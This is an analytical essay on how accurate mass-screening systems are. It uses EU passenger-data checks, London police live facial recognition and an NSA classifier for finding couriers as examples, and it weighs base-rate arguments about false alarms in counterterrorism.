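When the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the passenger-data law in 2022, it noted that the automated checks had wrongly identified five out of every six people they flagged, according to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*. Staff rejected about the same share of matches in 2018 and 2019. EDRi, a digital rights group, thought this figure alone showed that the checks were unsuitable for preventing terrorism. The Court allowed them with human review, but the powers must stay within what is strictly necessary, according to the press release on its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

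The rejected five sixths of matches include an unknown number that were correct. Many records lack a date of birth, without which staff may be unable to tell a wanted person from someone with the same name. One country told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of matches because such details were missing. Staff also reject matches that fall outside the law's purposes, for example when a passenger is wanted for too minor an offence.

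Staff can also pass on a match that produces no result. Of the 100,406 cases that Germany's unit passed on in 2025, 76,204 concerned objects, and the government has no analysis of their outcomes. That leaves about 24,200 other cases, if both figures count the same thing. In 12,819 cases, officers met the passenger and confirmed that this was the person police were looking for. The members of parliament who requested the figures pointed out that some people book a flight and never board it, which would explain part of the difference.

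Those 12,819 encounters, which included 5,408 targeted checks and 1,556 arrests, amount to 5% of the automated matches. The arrests amount to 0.6%. The system's precision is therefore 41%, 5% or 0.6%, depending on whether success means a confirmed match, a meeting with a wanted person or an arrest. Belgium's figures for 2025, reported in The Brussels Times' *Belgium made 80 arrests last year by analysing passenger data* (2026), start at a later stage, with alerts sent to the authorities. Its unit analysed 39.6 million journeys and sent 4,087 alerts, of which 313, or 8%, produced results such as arrests.

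Austria's early figures look much worse. According to epicenter.works, its unit received 7.6 million records in its first few months in 2019 and got about 490 hits a day, but confirmed only 51 hits in the whole period. Over roughly two and a half months, that is about one confirmed match in 700 hits. Most of the other passengers would have come to the attention only of the staff who rejected the match, though the group describes them as thousands of innocent people who could face damaging investigations.

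The same group's example of a city with a 1% false alarm rate is a poor model for these checks. The whole EU system flagged only 0.59% of passengers in 2019, so its false alarm rate must have been lower than that. If every match that German staff rejected in 2025 was a false alarm, the rate there was about 0.08%, or one passenger in 1,200. This is ten times the rate of the NSA's better random forest. Yet staff confirmed 41% of the German matches, while only 10% of the forest's flags would be correct if Pakistan had 1,000 courier phones. German staff confirmed a match for one passenger in 1,760, so their targets were at least 30 times as common as couriers would have been.

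Reviewing the matches still takes a lot of work. If the German unit's 100 staff did nothing else, each would have to clear about 2,500 matches a year, which allows about 40 minutes per match.

### How well do the behavioural profiles work?

Nearly all the German results come from database matches, which produced 242,427 cases in 2025. The profiles, which the government calls patterns, produced 4,615. The government did not publish separate figures for how many of each staff confirmed, but the totals show that the rate for database cases was between 39.5%, if staff confirmed every pattern case, and 41.4%, if they confirmed none. The rate for patterns could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

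The patterns flag about one passenger in 38,000. In October 2025 Germany was using 83 of them, one of which had been running since December 2021. The Federal Police had asked for 53 and customs for 27, which suggests that most look for border offences such as smuggling. These offences are probably much more common than terrorism.

EU countries also gave the Commission examples of success. In one, a passenger unknown to the police matched criteria based on earlier arrests of drug smugglers, and was carrying 4 kg of heroin. In another, the criteria picked out someone who might have been travelling to a terrorist training camp, and investigators later confirmed a link to a violent extremist group. These cases show that profiles can find people who are not on any list. But national authorities chose which cases to report, and they didn't say how many other passengers fitted the same profiles.

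Keeping better records would require better feedback from the authorities that receive the matches. In some countries, these authorities seldom tell the Passenger Information Unit what happened next, because of confidentiality, data protection or unfinished investigations, so the unit can't tell which of its criteria work. The Commission also found that national authorities had difficulty saying whether databases or profiles were more useful.

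In *Court ruling on passenger data*, Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament and a critic of the law, reads the 2022 judgment as forbidding the use of black-box machine learning to give passengers a risk score. On that reading, EU countries could write rules about routes and tickets, but could not train a model like the NSA's random forest on past offenders and use it to score everyone.

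### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) place cameras in public areas and use software to compare the faces of passers-by with those on a watchlist. The software raises an alert when two faces are similar enough. Officers then look at the two pictures and decide whether to speak to the person.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and wrongly flagged ten people. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers didn't stop four of the ten and spoke briefly to the other six. The false alarm rate was about one face in 300,000, or 0.0003%.

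If each arrest followed a correct alert about a different person, at least 962 of 972 alerts were correct, or 99%. Correct alerts that didn't lead to an arrest would raise that share. Even if most of the arrests had another cause and only 100 alerts were correct, the share would still be 91%. *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, another Metropolitan Police statement, reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces "last year", which hardly changes the result.

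The break-even rule predicts this. At least one face in about 3,100 raised a correct alert, nearly a hundred times the false alarm rate.

In a facial recognition pilot at some of London's busiest stations, the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the privacy group Big Brother Watch. The false alert rate was about the same as the Met's, but the precision was zero. At the Met's rate of correct alerts, the pilot should have produced about 106. Perhaps its watchlist was short, or the people on it didn't use those stations. The results reflect how rare targets were in those crowds more than how well the software tells faces apart, although Big Brother Watch called the figures laughable.

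Sussex Police, by contrast, scanned 180,000 faces and counted all 61 alerts as correct, so it described the technology as "100 percent" accurate, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms among 180,000 faces shows only that the true rate is probably below one in 60,000. Cameras with the Met's false alarm rate would have had a better than even chance of producing no false alarms in the same number of scans.

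### What counts as a correct alert?

Outsiders can assess a police force's alerts better when it publishes the outcome of each one. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) divides both true and false alerts into confirmed and unconfirmed. In five deployments in the city centre between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, the cameras scanned about 114,500 faces and raised 55 alerts. The force counted all 55 as true, but three were unconfirmed. Of the 52 confirmed alerts, 14 led to an arrest, 25 to some other outcome and 13 to no action.

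The share of alerts counted as correct was 100% by the force's own classification, 95% if only confirmed alerts count, and 25% if only arrests count. The 95% figure is the best measure of whether the software matched faces correctly. The 25% figure depends more on who was on the watchlist and what the police wanted with them.

Much of the argument in London is about that second question. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the Met's cameras flagged were not serious wanted criminals. This doesn't contradict the Met's count of ten false alerts, because an alert can identify someone correctly and still be a poor reason to stop them. As with Zaidan, people who disagree about the target will judge the same flag differently.

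The other dispute is over which people are wrongly flagged. Eight of the ten people whom the Met's cameras wrongly flagged were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether chance could easily produce this imbalance depends on whom the cameras scanned. If half of the faces scanned belonged to black people, at least eight of ten independent errors would involve black people about one time in 18. If a fifth did, the chance would be about one in 13,000. The Met would need to publish the make-up of the crowds it scanned, or a good estimate of it, to settle the matter.

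The makeup of the watchlist could also make errors fall unevenly, even if the software were equally good at telling apart faces of every colour. The software mistakes a passer-by for someone on the list who looks similar, so a list with many young black men on it gives a young black passer-by more chances of a false match. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, argues more broadly in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) that the technology disproportionately affects black and brown communities. Part of that burden depends on where the police put the cameras, because everyone who walks past is scanned, even if no alert follows.

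### Matching an identity and inferring a role

The Met's software has an easier task than the NSA's random forest had. It checks whether a face matches a particular person's picture on file, while the forest had to infer from someone's movements a role that the person was trying to hide. Very few strangers look alike enough for good software to confuse them, but thousands of traders and drivers travel as couriers do. Even if the Met's cameras caught only half of the listed people who walked past, an alert would have a likelihood ratio of about 150,000, or 24 times that of a flag from the better forest.

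Errors in face matching are also easier to find than errors in identifying couriers. An officer can usually establish who someone is in a few minutes, so the Met can count its false alerts and adjust the threshold. Questioning a man in Lahore would not establish whether he is an al-Qaeda courier. Developers can test face-matching software on large numbers of people whose identity they know, whereas the NSA had only seven known couriers to work with.

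However, matching finds only people who are already on the list. Someone else decided to put them there, perhaps on poor evidence, and a correct match does not check that decision. Even if a camera at Islamabad airport had recognised Zaidan correctly, the match would not have been evidence that he was a member of al-Qaeda.

The number of false alerts also depends on the length of the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the list, one false alert per 300,000 passers-by means one false match per three billion comparisons. Doubling the list would roughly double the false alerts at the same threshold. It would also add targets, so precision need not fall, but adding people who never visit the area would produce only more false alerts.

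Checks against passenger databases also match identities, but staff reject most of the matches because a name is a much weaker identifier than a face. Many people share the same name, and airlines sometimes misspell names or attach a title such as "Mr" to the surname. The Commission expects dates of birth to remove many false matches before staff see them. The advantage of matching over inference therefore depends on how well the identifier distinguishes one person from everyone else.

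### The three programmes compared

| | Phone-record tips, United States | Air passengers, Germany, 2025 | Facial recognition, London, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was screened | Mostly contacts of suspects' phones | 176.9 million passengers | Over 3 million faces |
| Flags | Tips to the FBI, total unclear | 247,042 matches | Probably at least 972 alerts |
| Share that held up | 1.2% | 41% | About 99% or more |
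| Who judged | The FBI | Passenger Information Unit staff | The Met |
| Standard | Significant contribution to detecting terrorism | Match confirmed and relevant | Face belongs to the listed person |
| Missed targets | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown on the street |

The standards in the table get easier to meet from left to right, which explains part of the rise in the share that held up. If the German standard were stricter and required an arrest, the share would be 0.6%. If the FBI had counted a tip as correct whenever the phone had been in contact with a suspect's phone, it would have reported nearly 100%.

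None of the three counts includes the targets that the search missed. In Germany, these would include wanted people who flew on private planes, which the passenger-data law doesn't cover. They would also include some who flew with airlines that weren't connected to the system. Those airlines carried about a tenth of passengers. For facial recognition, researchers can estimate sensitivity by putting volunteers on a watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. The Met says it has tested its technology with the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. But such a test can't measure how many wanted people cover their faces or turn down another street when they see the van.

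The rest of the difference comes from the base rate and the false alarm rate, and swapping the two systems' false alarm rates separates these effects. With the better forest's false alarm rate of 0.008%, the Met's cameras would have raised about 240 false alerts among three million faces. With 962 correct alerts, 80% of all alerts would still have been right, because listed people were fairly common in those crowds. With the Met's rate, the forest would have wrongly flagged about 180 of Pakistan's 55 million phones. If it had also correctly flagged 500 of 1,000 courier phones, 73% of its flags would have been right.

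## Deciding whether to screen a whole population

Terrorists are so rare that most flags from a program that scores everyone would be wrong. Critics of mass surveillance often argue from this rarity alone that such a program couldn't usefully find them. Several of the best-known calculations behind this claim exaggerate the problem, and none shows that a list of mostly wrong flags is useless.

### A billion false alarms for each plot

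In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, published on Schneier on Security in March 2006, the security technologist Bruce Schneier imagined a program that examines a trillion events a year, about ten calls, emails, purchases and other events per American per day. Ten of the trillion are terrorists plotting. The program wrongly flags 1% of innocent events and misses one in 1,000 real plots. It therefore raises ten billion false alarms a year, a billion for each real plot, and the police have to investigate 27 million potential plots every day.

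Schneier's arithmetic is right, but it counts events, and the police investigate people. Ten billion false alarms among 300 million Americans come to about 33 each, so the list would include practically everyone. Plotters also travel, make calls and buy materials over weeks or months, and a sensible program would combine these events into one score per person. If that program wrongly flagged 1% of people, it would raise three million false alarms, or 300,000 per plot. That is still too many to investigate, though about 3,300 times fewer than Schneier's figure. At the 0.008% false alarm rate of the NSA's better random forest, there would be 2,400 per plot.

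Schneier also wrote that every tip from the NSA's eavesdropping programme had been a false alarm. The FBI put the share of useful tips at 1.2%, so his claim was a slight overstatement.

### Is success "logically impossible"?

In *The Politics of Paranoia and Intimidation* (Rudmin, 2006), Floyd Rudmin, a psychologist at the University of Tromsø, calculated how many people the NSA's surveillance program would flag. He assumed that 1,000 of 300 million Americans were terrorists, and that the program would catch 40% of them and wrongly flag 0.01% of everyone else. It would then flag 400 terrorists and 30,000 other people. Rudmin called it "logically impossible" for mass surveillance to be an effective way to find terrorists. In July 2006, Schneier on Security's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* reprinted the calculation and endorsed Rudmin's conclusion.

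The first row of the table assumes a false alarm rate of 1%. The other two rows use Rudmin's figures.

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Terrorists flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is a terrorist | Increase over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 400 | 3 million | 1 in 7,500 | 40 times |
| 40% | 0.01% | 400 | 30,000 | 1 in 76 | 3,900 times |
| 90% | 0.001% | 900 | 3,000 | 23% | 69,000 times |

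With three million false alarms, the list would be too long for any agency to investigate thoroughly. With 30,000, the program would narrow 300 million people to a list of 30,400 that included 40% of the terrorists. Rudmin called even the last row useless because 23% is "well below flipping a coin". But as several of Schneier's readers pointed out within hours, tossing a coin for every American would flag 150 million people, including 500 terrorists, or one in 300,000.

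Every classifier makes errors, but that doesn't make screening a whole population for terrorists logically impossible. At 40% sensitivity, half of the flags would be right if the program wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 750,000. Perhaps nobody can build a program that accurate, but that depends on what evidence terrorists leave behind.

Rudmin's better point was that a system that is poor at finding terrorists could be excellent at finding the government's opponents. In a poll from May 2006, 30% of American voters wanted President Bush impeached. A program that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have a precision of about 97% (Rudmin says 98%). This is a good reason to worry about building such a program, but it isn't evidence that the NSA used one to find opponents, as Rudmin implied it did.

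### Where do the big ratios come from?

*100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017) concluded that algorithms don't work for detecting terrorism and gave the ratio in its title as a potential result. If a program catches nearly every terrorist, that ratio could result from a false alarm rate of 10% and a base rate of one in a million, or from a false alarm rate of 1% and a base rate of one in ten million, which means 30 terrorists in the United States. But at the error rates of the NSA's better forest, the base rate would have to be one in 625 million, or less than one terrorist in the country. The ratio therefore requires a crude classifier or an extraordinarily rare target, and shouldn't be read as a property of algorithms in general.

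People can also repeat a ratio without its assumptions. In 2013 several news outlets repeated a figure of 10,000 false positives per terrorist, which came from a blog post by Corey Chivers, a graduate student. He had assumed one terrorist per million people, so the figure implies a false alarm rate of about 1%. Chivers told Bialik that he had meant it as a thought experiment and was amazed at how the number had spread without that context.

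Some versions of the base-rate calculation contain simple errors. Techdirt's *Why Requiring Social Networks To Monitor Posts To Spot Terrorists Will Make* (2014) quotes an example in which an algorithm finds all 100 terrorists in the United Kingdom but misidentifies 0.01% of everyone else, "a further 60,000 people". But 60,000 is 0.1% of the population. At 0.01%, there would be about 6,000 false alarms, and one flagged person in 61 would be a terrorist instead of one in 601.

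### The case for screening anyway

*Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, a post on the CITP Blog, which is run by a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues that a search can be justified even though most flags will be wrong. In its example, a program scans a million messages, ten of them criminal, and about 1% of those it flags are criminal. According to the post, listening to ten innocent conversations could be justified if the eleventh lets the police stop a serious crime. The police can also raise the threshold until there are as few false alarms as they like, but they will then miss more criminals. A court that authorises the search can require them to count the false alarms and stop if there are too many.

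Experiments can then test whether any threshold is good enough. The post proposes running the program on real messages, without recording them, to count the flags, and then running it on messages already known to be criminal. Its author guessed that no threshold would pass with the speech recognition of the time.

Rudmin's own numbers strengthen the case for screening. If an investigator could check each flag in an hour, checking the list of 30,400 would take about 18 working years and turn up 400 terrorists, or one for every 76 hours of work. Few agencies would call that a waste. The list of three million would take nearly 1,800 working years, or more than four years for each terrorist found. Even that might seem worthwhile to someone who thought each terrorist was about to kill thousands of people.

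Critics also have to say what they would do instead. Peter Thall, a biostatistician, agreed that the NSA's search would produce an immense number of false positives, but told Bialik that he would very much like to know the alternative. The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report* adds that low-tech methods have false positives too. A tip from a jealous neighbour can be wrong, just as a classifier's flag can, and hardly anyone measures how often such tips are wrong.

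Screening a whole population might reduce how many innocent people are searched or closely monitored. Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) calls accurate prediction of this kind "speculative but feasible" and suggests that it could direct resources better and make monitoring less intrusive for most people. At an airport, where guards already search everyone, a program that exempted 95% of passengers would cut the number of innocent people searched. However, exempting people safely requires a very low miss rate. The NSA's random forest missed half of the known couriers, so it would be a poor way to choose whom to exempt. Such a program would also need records on everyone before it could exempt most of them.

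### What a false alarm costs

The harm of missing a terrorist doesn't by itself justify investigating everyone a classifier flags. If that harm is great enough to make a one-in-300,000 chance worth an hour's investigation, the agency should investigate the whole country. It can't, so it has to decide where the next hour would do the most good. Investigating flagged people has to do more good than following up informants' tips or known suspects' contacts, not just more than investigating people at random.

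The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a report for the US government, said that a programme must meet a stricter standard than being better than nothing. It called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", and predicted that false leads would take up more time than investigators could reasonably spend on them.

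The National Research Council's reasoning applies best to searches for anything unusual. The Council was more hopeful about searching for patterns that analysts already associate with terrorism, such as the preparations for an earlier attack. It thought these searches might uncover real plots, provided that people used the results only to decide what to investigate. The courier search falls between the two. The NSA had examples of its targets, but only seven, and software rather than an analyst worked out what they had in common.

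False alarms harm the people flagged in different ways from the investigators. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute told Bialik that a shop can mail catalogues at a dollar each and not mind if 95% go to the wrong people, while a wrong lead in a terrorism case wastes an investigation and may violate someone's rights. Most of the harm to that person falls outside the agency's budget, so its managers have little reason to avoid it. It can also be very hard for people to clear their names. Schneier on Security's *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* raises the question of how someone flagged for a crime they haven't yet committed could prove their innocence. The Council wanted every programme to offer meaningful redress to people it had wrongly harmed, which is difficult if they never learn they were flagged.

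Errors are harder to count than CITP Blog suggests. One of its readers objected that investigators who trust a program will find something suspicious about almost anyone it flags, and conclude that its false alarm rate is low. To avoid this, an agency would need to mix the flagged people with some chosen at random, and use reviewers who don't know which ones the program picked.

Targets also adapt. If couriers learn that the NSA looks for phones that travel between certain cities, they can leave theirs at home, while traders who don't know they look suspicious will keep carrying theirs. Suppose this cut the better forest's sensitivity from 50% to 10%. With 1,000 courier phones, it would find 100 and still raise 4,400 false alarms, so precision would fall from 10% to 2%. The analysts might not notice, because they can't count the couriers they miss. The Council did see a benefit in adaptation,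 because terrorists who have to abandon a proven method may do worse with a new one.

### Why banks can screen every card

Banks scan every card for signs of fraud, and hardly anyone calls this useless. Schneier argued that screening works for card fraud and not for terrorism because only card fraud meets three conditions: there are many cases, thieves follow a well-defined pattern, and a false alarm leads only to a phone call.

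By his figures, the United States had 900 million cards, and thieves used about ten million of them a year. The program he imagined for terrorism had a 1% false alarm rate. If it judged cards instead of events, 53% of its flags would be correct. Only about one flag in 3,000 would be correct if it judged people and 1,000 of 300 million were terrorists.

But this comparison has the same flaw as the trillion events. A bank has to judge purchases as they happen, and most purchases are legitimate, even on a card that a thief later uses. Suppose each card is used for 200 purchases a year, and each stolen card for five fraudulent ones. At the same error rates, only about 3% of the flags would be right. The average customer would get two unnecessary calls a year, which is annoying but tolerable. So rarity alone doesn't explain why banks succeed.

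Banks can easily check whether a purchase was fraudulent by asking the customer, and they use the answers to train their programs. If a bank misses a fraud, the customer usually complains. The National Research Council stressed that investigators of terrorism rarely have such "ground truth" to learn from, and the NSA could not verify that a man in Lahore was a courier by calling to ask him.

### Scoring everyone again each week

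A classifier that runs every week can misclassify each person up to 52 times a year. At a false alarm rate of 0.008%, the better forest would raise about 4,400 false alarms a week among 55 million phones, or about 229,000 a year. The number of different phones it wrongly flags depends on how often it flags the same ones again.

If the same phones are falsely flagged every week, the year's total stays at 4,400 phones. If each week's errors are independent, a phone's chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − (1 − 0.00008)⁵², or about 0.42%, and the total is about 228,000.

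Independent errors would be much easier to deal with, though they sound worse. On average, fewer than one innocent phone would be flagged three or more times in the year. If the forest also had an independent 50% chance of catching each courier each week, nearly every courier's phone would be flagged at least three times. Analysts could then ignore phones with fewer than three flags and have an almost perfect list.

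In practice, errors tend to recur for the same people, because the random forest measures habits. The people most likely to be wrongly flagged again are those whose ordinary lives resemble a courier's, such as lorry drivers, traders, reporters, students who go home to Peshawar at weekends, and people who keep swapping SIM cards to get a cheaper rate. Someone who makes one unusual trip for a wedding might be flagged once and never again.

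Suppose 20,000 phones belong to people with such habits, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm in any week. They would account for 2,000 of the 4,400 weekly false alarms. Everyone else's risk would be about one in 23,000. (These numbers are invented.)

| Who is wrongly flagged | Different phones in a year | Phones with three or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| The same phones every week | 4,400 | 4,400 |
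| Mostly people with courier-like habits | 145,000 | 18,000 |
| Anyone, independently each week | 228,000 | Fewer than 1 |

In the middle row, requiring three flags would clear almost everyone the forest flagged by chance. It would leave about 18,000 phones whose owners merely live like couriers and at most 1,000 that belong to couriers. Repeated scoring concentrates suspicion on the innocent people who most resemble targets. Their risk of being flagged is about 2,300 times that of everyone else, which the overall rate of 0.008% does not show.

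The people who are wrongly flagged may also be the people whose help an agency most needs. A trader on the Peshawar road is more likely than most Pakistanis to notice a real courier. One of Schneier's readers argued that airport screening is most likely to wrongly flag people close to terrorists, who will then be less willing to report suspicions about someone else.

### Questions to ask before screening everyone

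Doctors face a similar decision when they consider testing a whole population for a disease. They still use ten criteria that Wilson and Jungner drew up for the World Health Organization in 1968. The disease should be an important problem, with an accepted treatment, a recognisable early stage, and a course that doctors understand. There should be a suitable test that the public accepts, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable compared with other medical spending, and the search for cases should be continuous.

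None of the ten criteria sets a minimum precision. Medical screening can work with many false positives if a second test rules them out quickly and does little harm. The questions below adapt the criteria to other searches and add lessons from card fraud and the Council's report.

| Question | Answer for the courier search |
|---|---|
| Is finding one more target worth a lot? | Yes. The CIA found bin Laden by tracking a courier. |
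| Has someone fixed who counts as a target and what a flag may lead to? | Not clearly. The analysts sought couriers but counted any phone under surveillance as a good sign. |
| Are there enough known targets to learn from, and will new ones behave like them? | No. There were seven, and couriers can change their habits. |
| How many false alarms will there be, and who will suffer them? | About 4,400 per scan, with wide uncertainty. The analysts published nothing about who. |
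| Can someone settle a flag cheaply and without harming the person? | Only in part. Reading a file is cheap, but it may not show whether someone is a courier. |
| Would the public accept the search? | Nobody asked Pakistanis, who learned of it from a leak. |
| Would the same effort find more targets another way? | Possibly. A search among suspects' contacts might find more per hour, but would miss couriers with no such links. |
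| Will anyone count the results, and can people wrongly flagged get redress? | There is no public sign of either. |

Given these answers, the search was reasonable as an experiment and might have been useful for choosing which files to read. Using it to detain people, let alone kill them, would have required much better answers to the third, fourth and fifth questions.

An agency can answer several of the questions cheaply before it scans everyone. The National Research Council suggested hiding the records of past terrorists, such as the September 2001 hijackers, in a large database to see whether a program finds them. It considered passing this test necessary but not sufficient, because future attackers may behave differently. It also wanted agencies to try a program at a few sites before using it everywhere, and found little evidence that anyone had properly evaluated existing programs.

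### Would a better model change the answer?

If a new model cut the better random forest's false alarm rate tenfold without missing more couriers, it would flag 500 of 1,000 courier phones and 440 others, so more than half of its flags would be correct. London's cameras show that scanning everyone can be precise when the evidence is good enough.

But a face is far more distinctive than a travel pattern. If a trader and a courier leave the same phone records, any model that uses only those records must give them the same score. A more powerful model would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as payments or the content of messages, so greater accuracy would require more surveillance. It would also need more than seven known couriers, at least to show that it worked. And a model's error rates may change after an upgrade, as Evertz and colleagues found with a hate-speech detector in 2025.

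Newer models may help more with the follow-up than with the first scan. A program that could read a file reliably in seconds would remove much of the objection that follow-up takes too much of investigators' time. It wouldn't help the people flagged if it classified the same innocent trips as suspicious, and investigators would be tempted to flag many more people.

Evidence of how security agencies use such models becomes public years later. *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?*, a doctoral thesis (Ramati, 2025), examines the Israeli Security Agency's use of predictive AI in counterterrorism between 2015 and 2017. No agency appears to have published the false alarm rate of a more recent model in a search like the NSA's. The test CITP Blog proposed, counting flags without recording names, would still be a good start.
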